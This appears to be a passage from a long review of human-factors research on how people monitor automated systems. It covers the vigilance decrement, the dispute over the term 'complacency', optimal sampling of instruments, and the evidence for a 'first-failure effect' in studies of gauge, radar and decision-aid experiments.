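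In the single-failure design, a drop in detection can reflect either lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion, depending on the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals detected, F is the share of non-signals that draw a false alarm, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. When detection falls from 83 to 58 percent, z(H) falls from 0.97 to 0.21. If students falsely reported a malfunction on one percent of occasions both in practice and in the sessions, d′ falls from 3.29 to 2.54, which suggests they lost sensitivity. If their false-alarm rate instead fell from one percent in practice to 0.1 percent in the sessions, d′ stays at about 3.3, and the entire drop in detection comes from a stricter criterion.

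These false-alarm rates are invented, but an experimenter would need thousands of opportunities for a false alarm to distinguish a real rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. It is also unclear what counts as an opportunity on a continuous display, which has no separate trials. A very low false-alarm count in this experiment is therefore compatible with either explanation, though it does rule out the possibility that students who did well were pressing keys all the time.

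Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment that shows how a low count of false alarms can mislead. Thomson and colleagues had people respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects that nobody would mistake for an animal. For another group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. An analysis of all responses together showed sensitivity declining over time in both groups. When Thomson and colleagues compared responses to the four-legged creatures with responses to the tempting alternatives, the decline in sensitivity disappeared and only the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that sensitivity may still decline in some kinds of watch.

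The argument began when the theory entered this field. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that sensitivity declined. Jerison and Pickett suggested in the same year that the observer might stop looking. An observer who does so makes no detections and no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

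For the gauges, not looking is the most plausible of these explanations, since the single-task group caught 88 percent of failures over the same half hour. For the squares, a loss of sensitivity or a stricter criterion could well have contributed, because judging size can require real perceptual discrimination. The two groups whose detection declined over time may have declined for different reasons.

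Jerison later recounted disagreeing with the psychologist Donald Norman about the shortage of false alarms. Norman thought experimenters should alter the task so that observers made more of them. Jerison replied that the shortage might be a sign that the theory did not fit vigilance, and that changing the task could remove whatever made it a test of sustained attention. The same trade-off applies to single-failure experiments. Twenty failures per session would give each person a measurable detection rate but would also teach that person to expect failures.

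### What else changed between practice and the sessions

Molloy and Parasuraman concluded that their results agreed with earlier findings of inefficient monitoring, and that the inefficiency associated with automation occurs even when there is only one failure. To support the second conclusion, the comparison must isolate the effect of automation, but the practice block differed from the sessions in several other ways.

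A signal in the five-minute block came within five minutes, while a late failure came after twenty or more. The block also always came before the sessions, when students were freshest but least practised. Fatigue would make the sessions look worse than they should, and learning would make them look better. Nobody can tell from the data how the two effects balanced out.

The practice signal was also less rare, at one in five minutes (a rate of twelve an hour) rather than one in thirty (two an hour). Rarity alone can have a large effect. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (2021), participants monitored a display for targets in 110-second blocks, with 16 targets per block in an active condition and two in a monitoring condition. In the first block they missed 29 percent of targets in the active condition and 40 percent in the monitoring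 condition. Misses in the active condition fell over the first five blocks and levelled off at about 17 percent, while misses in the monitoring condition kept rising, to 76 percent by the final block. With only two targets per block, any single figure for the monitoring condition is unreliable, but the two conditions were clearly separated from the fourth block on. People can thus miss a growing share of rare targets even when no automation is involved.

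One possible explanation is expectation. An early theory held that observers continually average what they have seen and extrapolate from it. Klein and Feltmate describe later work that turned this into a measurable prediction that people start a watch by overestimating how often signals occur, respond too often, and then respond less until their rate roughly matches the signal rate. A reanalysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this pattern as a major source of the stricter criterion. A student who had just seen one signal in five minutes might well begin the first session expecting another within five minutes. After fifteen uneventful minutes, that student would have good reason to lower the estimate and spend more time on the fuel tanks.

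This would be a sensible adjustment, and someone monitoring by hand would make it too. The comparison therefore badly needed a group of twelve students who did all three tasks manually for thirty minutes, with a single malfunction early or late. The radar study had such a group, but this one did not. If those students had caught 80 percent of late malfunctions, the 1996 deficit would be due to the automation. If they had caught half, the experiment would have measured an ordinary vigilance decrement in an aircraft setting.

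A manual group would have been hard to arrange, because a person who monitors by hand normally corrects every malfunction. If the manual group had to correct the routine malfunctions that automation would have handled, its members would have many signals to detect, but without those malfunctions they would see fewer on the display than the automation group does. Either choice changes something besides who is in control. The fairest design would probably include the routine malfunctions but score only the one that corresponds to the automation's failure, because this preserves the workload that the automation is supposed to remove.

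The laboratory's follow-up to the 1993 study provides some evidence that the automation mattered, since people detected more malfunctions when they took back manual control of the gauges. But they then had many malfunctions to deal with, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of manual control from that of a higher rate of signals.

The squares group's results make it harder to attribute the whole deficit to the automation. Its members lost 42 points between practice and the sessions, and their detection also worsened from early to late, even though they had no tracking, fuel or engine tasks. The same cause may account for part, and possibly most, of the multiple-task group's 25-point deficit.

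### The three groups and theories of vigilance

Molloy and Parasuraman discussed what their findings meant for theories of vigilance. The most useful finding for that purpose is that detection fell over time in the simplest and most demanding of the three tasks, but not in the intermediate one, in which students only monitored gauges.

Norman Mackworth had explained the decrement with ideas from animal-learning research. A response that goes unrewarded is gradually inhibited, like a dog's response to a bell that no longer brings food. On this view, a single signal should be especially hard to detect, because the watcher gets no reinforcement before it arrives. The theory predicts a late decline wherever signals are rare, which fits two of the groups. But it doesn't explain why the single-task group showed no such decline, since those students also waited up to thirty minutes for one event.

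Later theories focus on how demanding the monitoring is. Hemmerich and colleagues divide them into overload theories, like the limited-attention account that Grier and colleagues defend, and underload theories, in which monotony leads people to withdraw from the task or let their minds wander. The multiple-task group fits the overload theories, because two manual tasks competed for attention. Unless telling sizes apart was itself exhausting, the squares group fits the underload theories, and neither kind of theory explains both groups.

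Some researchers have combined the two ideas by placing underload and overload at opposite ends of one scale, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a recent study in which detection declined sharply under low and high load but not under intermediate load. This closely resembles the 1996 pattern. They add that the effect does not always replicate. The 1996 groups are also a poor test of it, because the squares, the gauges and the full simulation differed in what people looked at as well as in how much work they did, so nobody can confidently place the three on a single scale of load. The single-task group also caught nearly everything, which left little room for a decline to appear.

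An explanation based on competing opportunities may suit the multiple-task group better. On this account, mental resources stay constant through the watch, and people keep comparing, perhaps unconsciously, what they gain by attending to one thing with what they could gain by attending to another. A student gets an immediate benefit from looking at a drifting circle and two draining fuel tanks, but no benefit from looking at the gauges until the one failure occurs. The squares group had nothing else on the screen to attend to, so only the students' own thoughts could compete for their attention. The theory allows for both kinds of competition. This flexibility is a strength, but it also makes the theory difficult to refute with two results per person.

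According to a related proposal, the resource-control account, mind-wandering is the mind's default state and staying on task takes executive control. That control weakens with time, partly because people adopt less effortful ways of working once they realize the target is unlikely to appear. If so, a lone failure would be particularly easy to miss late in a session. Hemmerich and colleagues report some initial support for the account but think researchers have not tested it extensively.

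The 1996 data cannot distinguish between these theories. Klein and Feltmate doubt that anyone should expect them to, because they think the decrement has several causes that operate at once, to different degrees in different situations. They also criticize the usual way of testing such theories, in which researchers manipulate one factor and check whether the result agrees with their preferred explanation. This method can mislead because different theories can predict the same result. The squares and the full simulation, for example, produced the same early-late pattern, but either one alone would have looked like confirmation of a different theory.

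Another criticism is that the decrement may not be a natural phenomenon. Peter Hancock has argued that it arises because experimenters impose the watch on people, so it tells us more about laboratories than about work. The students in 1996 had little at stake when a simulated engine malfunctioned. Hemmerich and colleagues acknowledge that stakes may matter, citing a study in which mammogram readers did not become worse at detecting signs of cancer over time. But they reject the general criticism because drivers of automated cars do become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and similar declines appear in surveillance and military monitoring. Pilots fall somewhere among these cases, since they have more at stake than students and see far fewer events than radiologists.

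### The second failure

Each student encountered one automation failure in each of two sessions, so performance on the first failure can be compared with performance on the second. Session order did not affect detection, and students did no better on the second failure than on the first. A first-failure effect would have produced an improvement, so the experiment does not support one.

The experiment gives very little evidence against a first-failure effect either, because it could have missed a moderate one. For an exact paired test on all 36 students to detect the effect, at least six more students would have to catch the second failure than caught the first, an improvement of 17 percentage points. Six would be enough only if no student caught the first and missed the second. The single-task group could contribute little, since it missed only three failures in 24. Within the multiple-task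 group, six more students would be an improvement of 50 points.

Fatigue further complicates the comparison, as it did in the radar experiment. By the second failure, students had already done two practice blocks and a full session, and their tiredness could have cancelled out any tendency to check more often after the first failure.

People also have to notice a failure to learn from it. The multiple-task group detected 58 percent of failures overall, so if detection was about equal in its two sessions, seven of the twelve students noticed the failure in their first session. The other five would have started the second session without having seen the automation fail, unless someone told them about the first failure. A second-session average over all twelve mixes their results with those of the seven who had seen a failure.

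The seven also differed from someone whose automation has just failed for the first time in years. They had been responsible for a signal that appeared during practice, and had then seen a single failure in half an hour. Because each session included only one failure, the sessions provide no evidence of how such people respond to a third or fourth. To measure a first-failure effect, an experimenter has to let the automation keep failing and compare the later responses with the first at a similar point in the watch.

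## 1997 to 2007: Repeating the test and disputing the word "complacency"

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, included the manual comparison that the 1996 experiment lacked. Their participants were experienced air traffic controllers working in a simulation of Free Flight, a plan for pilots and controllers to share decisions about keeping aircraft apart. Controllers would need help predicting conflicts under this plan, so the experimenters gave them an aid that predicted them.

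In the first experiment, the aid worked reliably. Controllers performed better with it, and their mental workload fell. In the second experiment, the aid was imperfect and missed one conflict. Controllers detected that conflict better by hand than with the aid.

This is stronger evidence for a single-failure deficit than the 1996 result, because it compares the same conflict with and without automation, whereas the 1996 result compared a long session with a short practice block. It is also inconsistent with the 1989 radar study, in which students with and without the aid detected about the same number of conflicts. The most likely reason is that searching for conflicts is only part of a controller's job, while it was nearly all the students had to do. But the two studies also differed in traffic, displays and participants, and each provides limited evidence because it tested only one conflict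 per person.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements, which earlier experimenters had to guess at. Controllers who missed the conflict had made fewer fixations, the short pauses in which the eye takes in detail, than those who caught it. The record does not show why at least some of them looked less, since a controller busy with another aircraft would produce the same pattern as one who had decided to leave the aid alone. It also does not show how many fixations would have been enough. The aid was supposed to reduce how much controllers had to look, and the lower workload in the first experiment suggests that it did.

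### Bailey and Scerbo: one failure, three sessions

Nathan Bailey, a doctoral student at Old Dominion University, asked what happens when automation is about as reliable as real equipment. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Bailey varied the reliability of the system and how demanding the displays were to monitor. The second study also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Bailey and Mark Scerbo, who had supervised the work, published it as an article, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007).

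Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring in these studies. With highly reliable systems, people also got worse at monitoring as they gained experience. The studies compared levels of reliability rather than automation with manual control, so they extend the 1993 finding of May, Molloy and Parasuraman to more lifelike systems but do not measure a single-failure deficit.

The complexity of the monitoring task was one of the most important influences. People did worse on displays that took more thought, and they kept getting worse on those displays with experience. That may help to explain why the students who judged squares in 1996 missed far more than those who only watched gauges. Comparing or combining values takes more effort at every look than noticing that a pointer has moved off centre, and people can cut back on that effort when nothing ever seems to be wrong.

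Bailey's phrase "a single automation failure over three experimental sessions" could mean one failure in each session or one failure in total. If each session had one failure, a decline across sessions would mean that people handled the third failure worse than the first, the reverse of a first-failure effect. If there was only one failure in total, it cannot show a trend, and the decline with experience must come from the other failures in the studies. The reported decline fits one failure per session slightly better, but it does not establish which design was used. Neither design would support a first-failure effect.

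### Moving the gauges, testing pilots, practising longer

Some explanations for poor monitoring suggest a simple design fix. One is that people miss failures because the automated display is off to the side. In the earlier gauge experiments, the manual tasks were in the middle of the screen and the automated gauges were at the edge.

In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand for four half-hour sessions over two days. For six, the automation was 87.5 percent reliable throughout, and for the other six its reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. As in 1993, people monitored poorly when reliability was constant but not when it varied. Those who monitored poorly were not trading accuracy on the gauges for speed or for better performance on the other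 tasks.

With six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the new position. The test was also weaker than it looks, because people have to watch the tracking circle almost all the time and so aren't looking at the gauges, wherever the gauges are. Duley and colleagues dealt with this in 1997 by laying the gauges over the tracking task, so that anyone following the circle was also facing the gauges. People still monitored them poorly. They may have looked at the gauges without noticing them, as a driver can look through a dirty windscreen for an hour without noticing the dirt.

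Indramani Singh, the lead researcher on the 1997 display study, later continued this work at Banaras Hindu University. In *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008) conclude from the display experiments that people miss failures because of a failure of attention, not of visual scanning. The overlay result supports this, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because eye movements showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked less. People can miss a failure because they do not look or because they look without taking anything in, and moving a display can at best help with the first problem.

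Contrary to another hope, experience did not make pilots immune. In 1998, Singh and co-workers published a comparison of pilots and non-pilots that found the same kind of inefficient monitoring in both. Experience may well reduce the problem, since the eight pilots tested earlier by the Catholic University group had lost less performance under automation than non-pilots did. It had not removed the problem in air traffic controllers either.

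Around 2000, Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of manual practice on all three tasks before turning on the automation. The longer practice did not improve their detection of failures, and people still monitored the automation worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied.

In 2005 Singh's group lengthened the training again. People with more training detected slightly more failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection fell from session to session and from block to block. Longer practice with the automation itself made no difference.

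More surprisingly, the same group found that telling people how they were doing did not improve detection. It should have helped if people monitored poorly mainly because the gauge task gives them no sign of a miss. People who heard that they had done well did feel afterwards that the task had taken less effort. An hour of practice and some feedback are very little compared with a pilot's career, so these null results rule out little more than a quick fix.

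### How often should anyone look?

All of these experimenters counted a missed failure as complacency. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a similar experiment with 120 non-pilots, define complacency as the "inability to detect an automation malfunction". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, specialists in how people supervise machines, objected to this usage in 2000. They wrote that to call behavior complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

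Their objection starts from the fact that a supervisor has several things to monitor and can look at only one at a time. An ideal supervisor would look more often at whatever changes quickly or does the most damage when it goes wrong, but would still miss some failures that began and ended while they were properly looking at something else. A miss is therefore not proof that anyone was complacent. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal supervisor would check the automation, then measure how often the real one did and find that it was less. Moray later used "eutactic" for people who check at about the ideal rate and "sceptical" for those who check more than they need to.

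The gauge task, for example, has 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, or 96 an hour. If the automation handled 99.9 percent of them, it would miss one in 1,000, or about one every ten and a half hours. Each missed malfunction would stay on the screen for ten seconds.

Someone who looks at the gauges every ten seconds will catch every failure, if we ignore the moment it takes to press the key. That is 360 looks an hour, or 3,750 looks for each failure caught. With automation that is 87.5 percent reliable and fails twelve times an hour, the same schedule takes only 30 looks per failure.

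People who look less often catch fewer failures. If they look every T seconds, and T is more than ten, the chance that a look falls within a ten-second failure is 10/T. Looking every 20 seconds catches half the failures, and looking every 30 seconds catches a third, which is about the share the constant-reliability group caught in 1993.

Whether more looks are worthwhile depends on what they cost. Let c be the cost of one look, in worse tracking and fuel management, let L be the loss from a missed failure, and let λ be the number of failures per second. Looking every T seconds then costs, per second,

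c/T + λL(1 − 10/T), which equals λL + (c − 10λL)/T.

If 10λL is larger than c, every additional look lowers the total, so the best schedule is a look every ten seconds. If it is smaller, each look raises the total, so it is best not to look at all. The two are equal when L/c = 1/(10λ), which means a missed failure counts as much as 30 looks at 87.5 percent reliability and as much as 3,750 at 99.9 percent.

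A student who completely ignores the more reliable gauges, and so misses the one failure, may therefore be doing the right thing. Students lost little by missing a simulated malfunction, and the Navy experiment's instruction to concentrate on tracking and fuel gave participants more reason not to check for one.

The same calculation makes the crews' monitoring in the two accidents much harder to defend. A missed failure in an airliner can kill hundreds of people, so L is very large and the best schedule depends almost entirely on how long a failure can safely go unseen. The Eastern crew had nearly five minutes between the jolt that probably released the altitude hold and the impact. Checking the altimeter once a minute would probably have saved them, and with three people in the cockpit it would have taken very little effort.

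The example is simplified. People do not check instruments on a fixed schedule, but return sooner to a pointer that was close to its limit, or moving fast, when they last saw it. This habit works well for equipment that drifts out of range, but does not help with the simulated gauges, which go wrong in a single jump. The ideal rate also depends on L and c, so an experimenter who claims that a student checks too little has to assign a value to a missed malfunction in a desktop simulation.

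### What Bagheri and Jamieson's model showed

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard. They repeated the 1993 experiment and also found that people monitored constant, highly reliable automation poorly. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), they then calculated the best way to divide attention among the three flight tasks and assigned a penalty to each departure from it.

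In their model, the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is. The same is true of the simple example above if missing a failure is bad enough, because the schedule then depends on the ten seconds a failure lasts and not on the failure rate.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, though, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as evidence against complacency. If people gradually come to rely too much on automation, their monitoring should become less efficient with experience.

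That is a good argument against the account that Parasuraman and colleagues had borrowed from Langer, in which a person's attitude to a device becomes more fixed with each encounter. It is a weaker argument against complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense. If the best strategy does not depend on reliability, highly reliable automation did not justify looking at the gauges less often. The people who had it were further from the best strategy than the others, and if that was because they looked too seldom, they meet the critics' own definition. A single cost figure cannot show this, because looking too often also raises the cost.

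The improvement over time also seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that participants got worse with experience. Both results could be right, because someone may learn to waste fewer looks and still catch fewer failures, particularly when failures are very rare. Bailey and Scerbo also used more reliable systems and several displays, some of them hard to read.

*The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) took up the more practical question of how monitoring changes when reliability depends on context. Automation often fails more in some circumstances than in others, and a supervisor who knows why can monitor it more closely at those times. Merritt and colleagues review this literature in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) and report that complacency is more likely with highly reliable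 systems, particularly when nobody explains the aid's behavior. This fits the optimal-sampling argument well, because a person without an explanation has to spread checks evenly over hours in which almost none will find a failure.

### Does trust explain it?

In ordinary speech a complacent person trusts too much, so several researchers asked people how much they trusted the automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had published a questionnaire for this in 1993, with 20 items about everyday devices such as cash machines and cruise control. People's scores were stable between occasions, with a correlation of 0.87. But the questionnaire's developers argued that a trusting attitude leads to complacent behavior only when combined with another factor, such as heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

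Bailey found that people who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored less well overall. Trust also rose with the system's reliability, and monitoring got worse as trust rose.

This is weak evidence that trust caused the misses, because the system's reliability may have caused both the trust and the misses. Suppose ten people supervise a mediocre system, rate their trust at 5 out of 10 and catch 60 percent of its failures, while ten others supervise an excellent one, rate their trust at 8 and catch 40 percent. Across all twenty, higher trust goes with poorer monitoring. Yet within each group, the more trusting people might monitor as well as the rest, and the excellent system may get less attention because it needs less. To separate trust from reliability, an experimenter would have to compare people who supervise the same system, or change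 their trust without changing what the automation does.

A person who rates a 99.9 percent reliable system as trustworthy is right, and may also be right to check it rarely. The rating can't show whether that person checks it so rarely that it is dangerous.

### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey answered the critics in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which moved the explanation of complacency from attitude to attention. They argued that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention and receive more of it. The paper treated complacency as closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice or to do nothing because the computer has given no prompt. It attributed both to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation.

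The preceding decade's evidence fits this fairly well. A shortage of attention would explain why people who only watch the gauges do well, why moving the gauges does not help, and why professionals have the same trouble as students. It would also account for both the controllers who looked less and the people who missed failures on the overlaid gauges, since a person can stop attending to a display with or without looking away.

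Parasuraman and Manzey's account does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because an ideal supervisor would also pay less attention to something that rarely goes wrong. The best reason to think that people reduce their attention more than an ideal supervisor would comes from experiments with unreliable automation. In one that Merritt and colleagues describe, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than by hand. Automation that fails often should be checked often, and people did not check it often enough to match their manual performance. As in the earlier comparisons with manual control, though, people working by hand also had more signals to respond to.

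By 2019 researchers had largely accepted the critics' definition of complacency. Merritt and colleagues write that definitions generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs badly as a result. Researchers have often measured complacency as a failure to detect an error or a slow response to one, but these measures capture only the bad performance. The 1996 experiment showed a single-failure deficit, but it did not record where students looked or determine what an ideal observer would have done, so it leaves open whether the students were complacent in this stricter sense.

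## 1999 to 2014: The first failure compared with later ones

While researchers argued over the word "complacency", a group at the University of Illinois asked whether people handle the first failure of an automated system worse than later ones. Merlo, Wickens and Yeh named this difference the first-failure effect in a 1999 technical report and a 2000 paper.

Their study examined how reliability affects the usefulness of cueing, in which a computer marks a target's predicted location. They reported that a wrong cue did more harm the first time than it did later. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) describes a later experiment with the same kind of task. Participants looked for hidden targets in a distant scene while doing a monitoring task on a helmet-mounted or handheld display, and the experimenters varied how accurately the cue located the target.

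Someone who follows a wrong cue and finds nothing at the marked spot has probably learned that the cue can be wrong, but a person who misses a malfunction on the engine gauges because they overlooked a pointer's shift gets no such lesson.

### How the 1996 study became evidence for the effect

Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention HMI 02-03*, a review for the US Army, separated the harm caused by a system's first failure from the harm caused by later ones. They also found that a system's reliability was only weakly related to how much it helped when it worked or how much harm it did when it failed.

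Sanchez's doctoral dissertation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (2006), explains why the first failure is treated separately from later ones. Each success raises a person's expectations of the automation, so a first failure after many successes is more surprising than a later one and can reduce trust and reliance more. Wickens and Xu thought the size of the effect depended largely on what people had been told beforehand.

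An overall reliability figure doesn't show when the errors happened. Sanchez compares two imaginary systems that are both 70 percent reliable after ten events but fail at different times. Someone whose system failed at the start would see a later failure differently from someone whose system had worked perfectly until then.

This reasoning is about trust and reliance after a failure, whereas a first-failure effect in detection is about whether people notice the failure at all. A drop in trust would help people detect the next failure only if it made them check more and the extra checks were the kind that would reveal that failure, and neither is guaranteed.

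The 25-point deficit in the 1996 experiment is an effect of a first failure, but the experiment can't support the claim that first failures have larger effects than later ones.

Sanchez's dissertation does not separate the two claims. It calls the evidence for the first-failure effect limited, then cites Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 paper in support of the effect and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu against it. The 1996 paper came closest to testing the effect when it compared each student's two sessions, and it found no improvement.

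### Two studies that disagreed

In a 2007 study, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had people make simulated battlefield decisions under time pressure with the help of automation that was sometimes wrong. Participants did worse at the first failure than at later ones.

Time pressure makes this result plausible, because someone in a hurry has a strong reason to accept the computer's advice until it turns out to be bad. But practice could also explain it. People who reach their second or third failure have done the task more, so they may be better at making the decision by themselves, whatever they now think of the automation. Comparing early and late failures within the same person can't separate the two explanations. In the radar study, by contrast, tiredness worked against people's performance on the later failure.

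Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, found no consistent first-failure effect, even though Wickens was one of the three researchers who had named it. Pilots in a flight simulator had to avoid another aircraft, using a display that predicted where both aircraft were heading. In the second experiment the prediction was occasionally wrong, which hurt the pilots' performance, particularly when the wrong prediction showed a more complex conflict.

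The pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was, and they divided their attention fairly appropriately between its forecast and the aircraft's actual positions. That may explain the missing first-failure effect, because a pilot who already expects some bad predictions learns little from the first one.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey called the evidence on the first-failure effect equivocal.

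### The same moment with and without an earlier failure

An experimenter can separate the effect of an earlier failure from the effects of practice and tiredness by giving two groups the same failure at the same point in the session, when only one group has already experienced a failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey did this with 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation* (2010).

The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with five subsystems. When something broke, a red light came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The students could accept the diagnosis or check it first by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

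All participants had about four hours of training on the first day and had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them always to check its diagnoses.

The session ended with a wrong diagnosis in all four groups. Two groups had received only correct diagnoses until then, five in one group and twenty in the other. The other two groups had the same schedules but also began with a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

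Nine of the 44 students encountering their first failure accepted the wrong diagnosis (20 percent), compared with two of the 44 who had already encountered one (5 percent). This difference of about 16 percentage points is the clearest measurement of a first-failure effect in the period.

The result is still fragile. Reichenbach and colleagues' chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.049. If one more of the experienced students had accepted the diagnosis, neither test would have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Wilson's method gives a plausible range of 11 to 35 percent for the first group and 1 to 15 percent for the second, so the true difference could be small or much larger than 16 points.

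Reichenbach and colleagues report only how the students responded to the last failure, not how many of the experienced students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the start. The result is therefore a difference between people and can't show how much any one student improved.

This result also concerns wrong advice. The red light alerted every student to a fault, whereas the students at the engine gauges had to notice an event that the automation had missed. In earlier experiments with the same system, between 20 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis after a period of correct ones. That range is wide, so the size of any first-failure effect probably depends heavily on the aid and the training.

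The early failure changed what people did for the rest of the session. In the two long groups, students who had experienced it looked at 97.4 percent of the information they needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for those who had not. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed near its maximum even after their trust returned. Their trust fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first.

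Lee and Moray had found something similar in 1992 with an automatic pump in a simulated plant. As Sanchez describes their results, a failure after a period of good operation significantly reduced trust, while a failure after other failures had little effect. Trust even began to rise during a long run of failures, perhaps because people had got used to a faulty system.

### Deer in front of a harvester

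Sanchez's experiments show in the most detail how people's checking changes as failures accumulate. In a simulation of an agricultural vehicle, 140 people steered by hand while an automated system warned them of deer. They could see ahead only while holding down the space bar, which stopped them from steering, so each check interrupted their steering and left a record.

During the hour, the system made ten errors of one kind and then, near the end, one of the other kind. The ten errors were false alarms for half the participants and misses, in which a deer appeared without a warning, for the other half. The 20 participants with experience of farm vehicles encountered errors spread through the session. The 120 without it encountered errors either throughout the session, only in the first half hour or only in the second.

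Sanchez counted how many people looked outside just before and just after each error. The number did not jump sharply after errors in general. People shifted towards checking fairly gradually, and Sanchez notes that Victor Riley had also found in 1996 that people did not use automation any less after a failure.

The exception was the first error after 30 minutes of perfect operation. Among the younger adults without farming experience, three more of the roughly ten people in the false-alarm group checked during alarms, as did five more of the roughly ten in the misses group. When errors began early, the first one brought no consistent change. Sanchez attributes this to low initial expectations, since most people were looking outside in the first minute anyway.

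This agrees with Wickens and Xu's account of rising expectations, but most of the extra checks in the misses group came during alarms. Those checks could not catch a deer that the system missed, because such a deer appears when there is no alarm. Only one more person in that group looked outside while the system was quiet. The first failure evidently made people warier of the system before they had worked out what kind of mistake it made.

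The false-alarm and misses groups did eventually differ in how they treated alarms. In the groups whose errors began after half an hour, this took about 12 minutes of errors. If the ten errors were roughly evenly spaced, people had encountered about four of them by then. In the groups that encountered errors earlier, it took about 30 minutes.

Sanchez called this partial evidence for a possible first-error effect. In a 2014 paper, Sanchez and colleagues used the same simulated vehicle and again judged the support for the effect to be limited.

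### The studies side by side

| Study and task | First failure | Later failures | Did people learn of a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone, 1989: conflicts on a radar display | 20 of 20 detected | 15 of 20 detected, late in the session | Nobody missed the first |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996: engine gauges and other tasks | No order effect between the two sessions | No better than the first | The gauges gave no sign |
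| Merlo, Wickens and Yeh, 1999 and 2000: cued search for targets | Worse | Better | Unclear |
| Wickens and colleagues, 2000: avoiding another aircraft | No consistent difference | No consistent difference | Pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was |
| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007: battlefield decisions | Worse | Better | Unclear |
| Sanchez, 2006: deer in front of a farm vehicle | More checking afterwards, if it followed 30 minutes without errors | Gradual change in checking | Yes, a collision message |
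| Reichenbach and colleagues, 2010: faults in a life-support system | 35 of 44 rejected the wrong diagnosis | 42 of 44 rejected it | Yes, the alarm stayed red |

The tasks differ too much for the results to be averaged. Three of the seven studies found better performance on later failures, and Sanchez's study measured checking, which is only indirectly related to detection. The radar study found worse performance on later failures. Bailey and Scerbo's three sessions are too ambiguous in design to include, but their participants got worse with experience.

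### When later failures are easier to catch

In the life-support task, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so even the students who had been fooled discovered their mistake. The engine gauges gave no such sign, so only the students who caught the first failure could learn from it.

This difference can hide a first-failure effect. Suppose people catch a failure with probability p while they think the automation is sound, and with a higher probability q once they know that it fails. If everyone finds out about the first failure, detection rises from p to q, a gain of q − p. If only those who caught it find out, detection of the second failure is

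pq + (1 − p)p,

and the gain is p(q − p).

In the 1996 multiple-task group, the detection rate was 0.58. If knowing about a failure had returned the students to their practice rate of 0.83, detection would have risen by 25 percentage points with feedback and about 15 without it. In a group of twelve, that is three more detections with feedback and fewer than two without. The experiment was too small to find either gain, but because the gauges gave no feedback, the expected gain was smaller and harder to detect.

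Even 15 points is probably too high, because the calculation treats everyone as equally likely to check. People who check often are the most likely to catch the first failure, and they have the least to learn from it. People who rarely check will probably miss it and learn nothing. In the extreme case, where some people always check and the rest never do, the detection rate is the same for the first and second failures.

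Feedback alone does not seem to be enough, though. Singh's group found that telling people how well they were monitoring did not help them detect failures, and Sanchez's participants, who saw a collision message after every miss, still adapted only after several errors. A specific failure with serious consequences may teach people more than a general report on their performance, but none of these studies compared the two.

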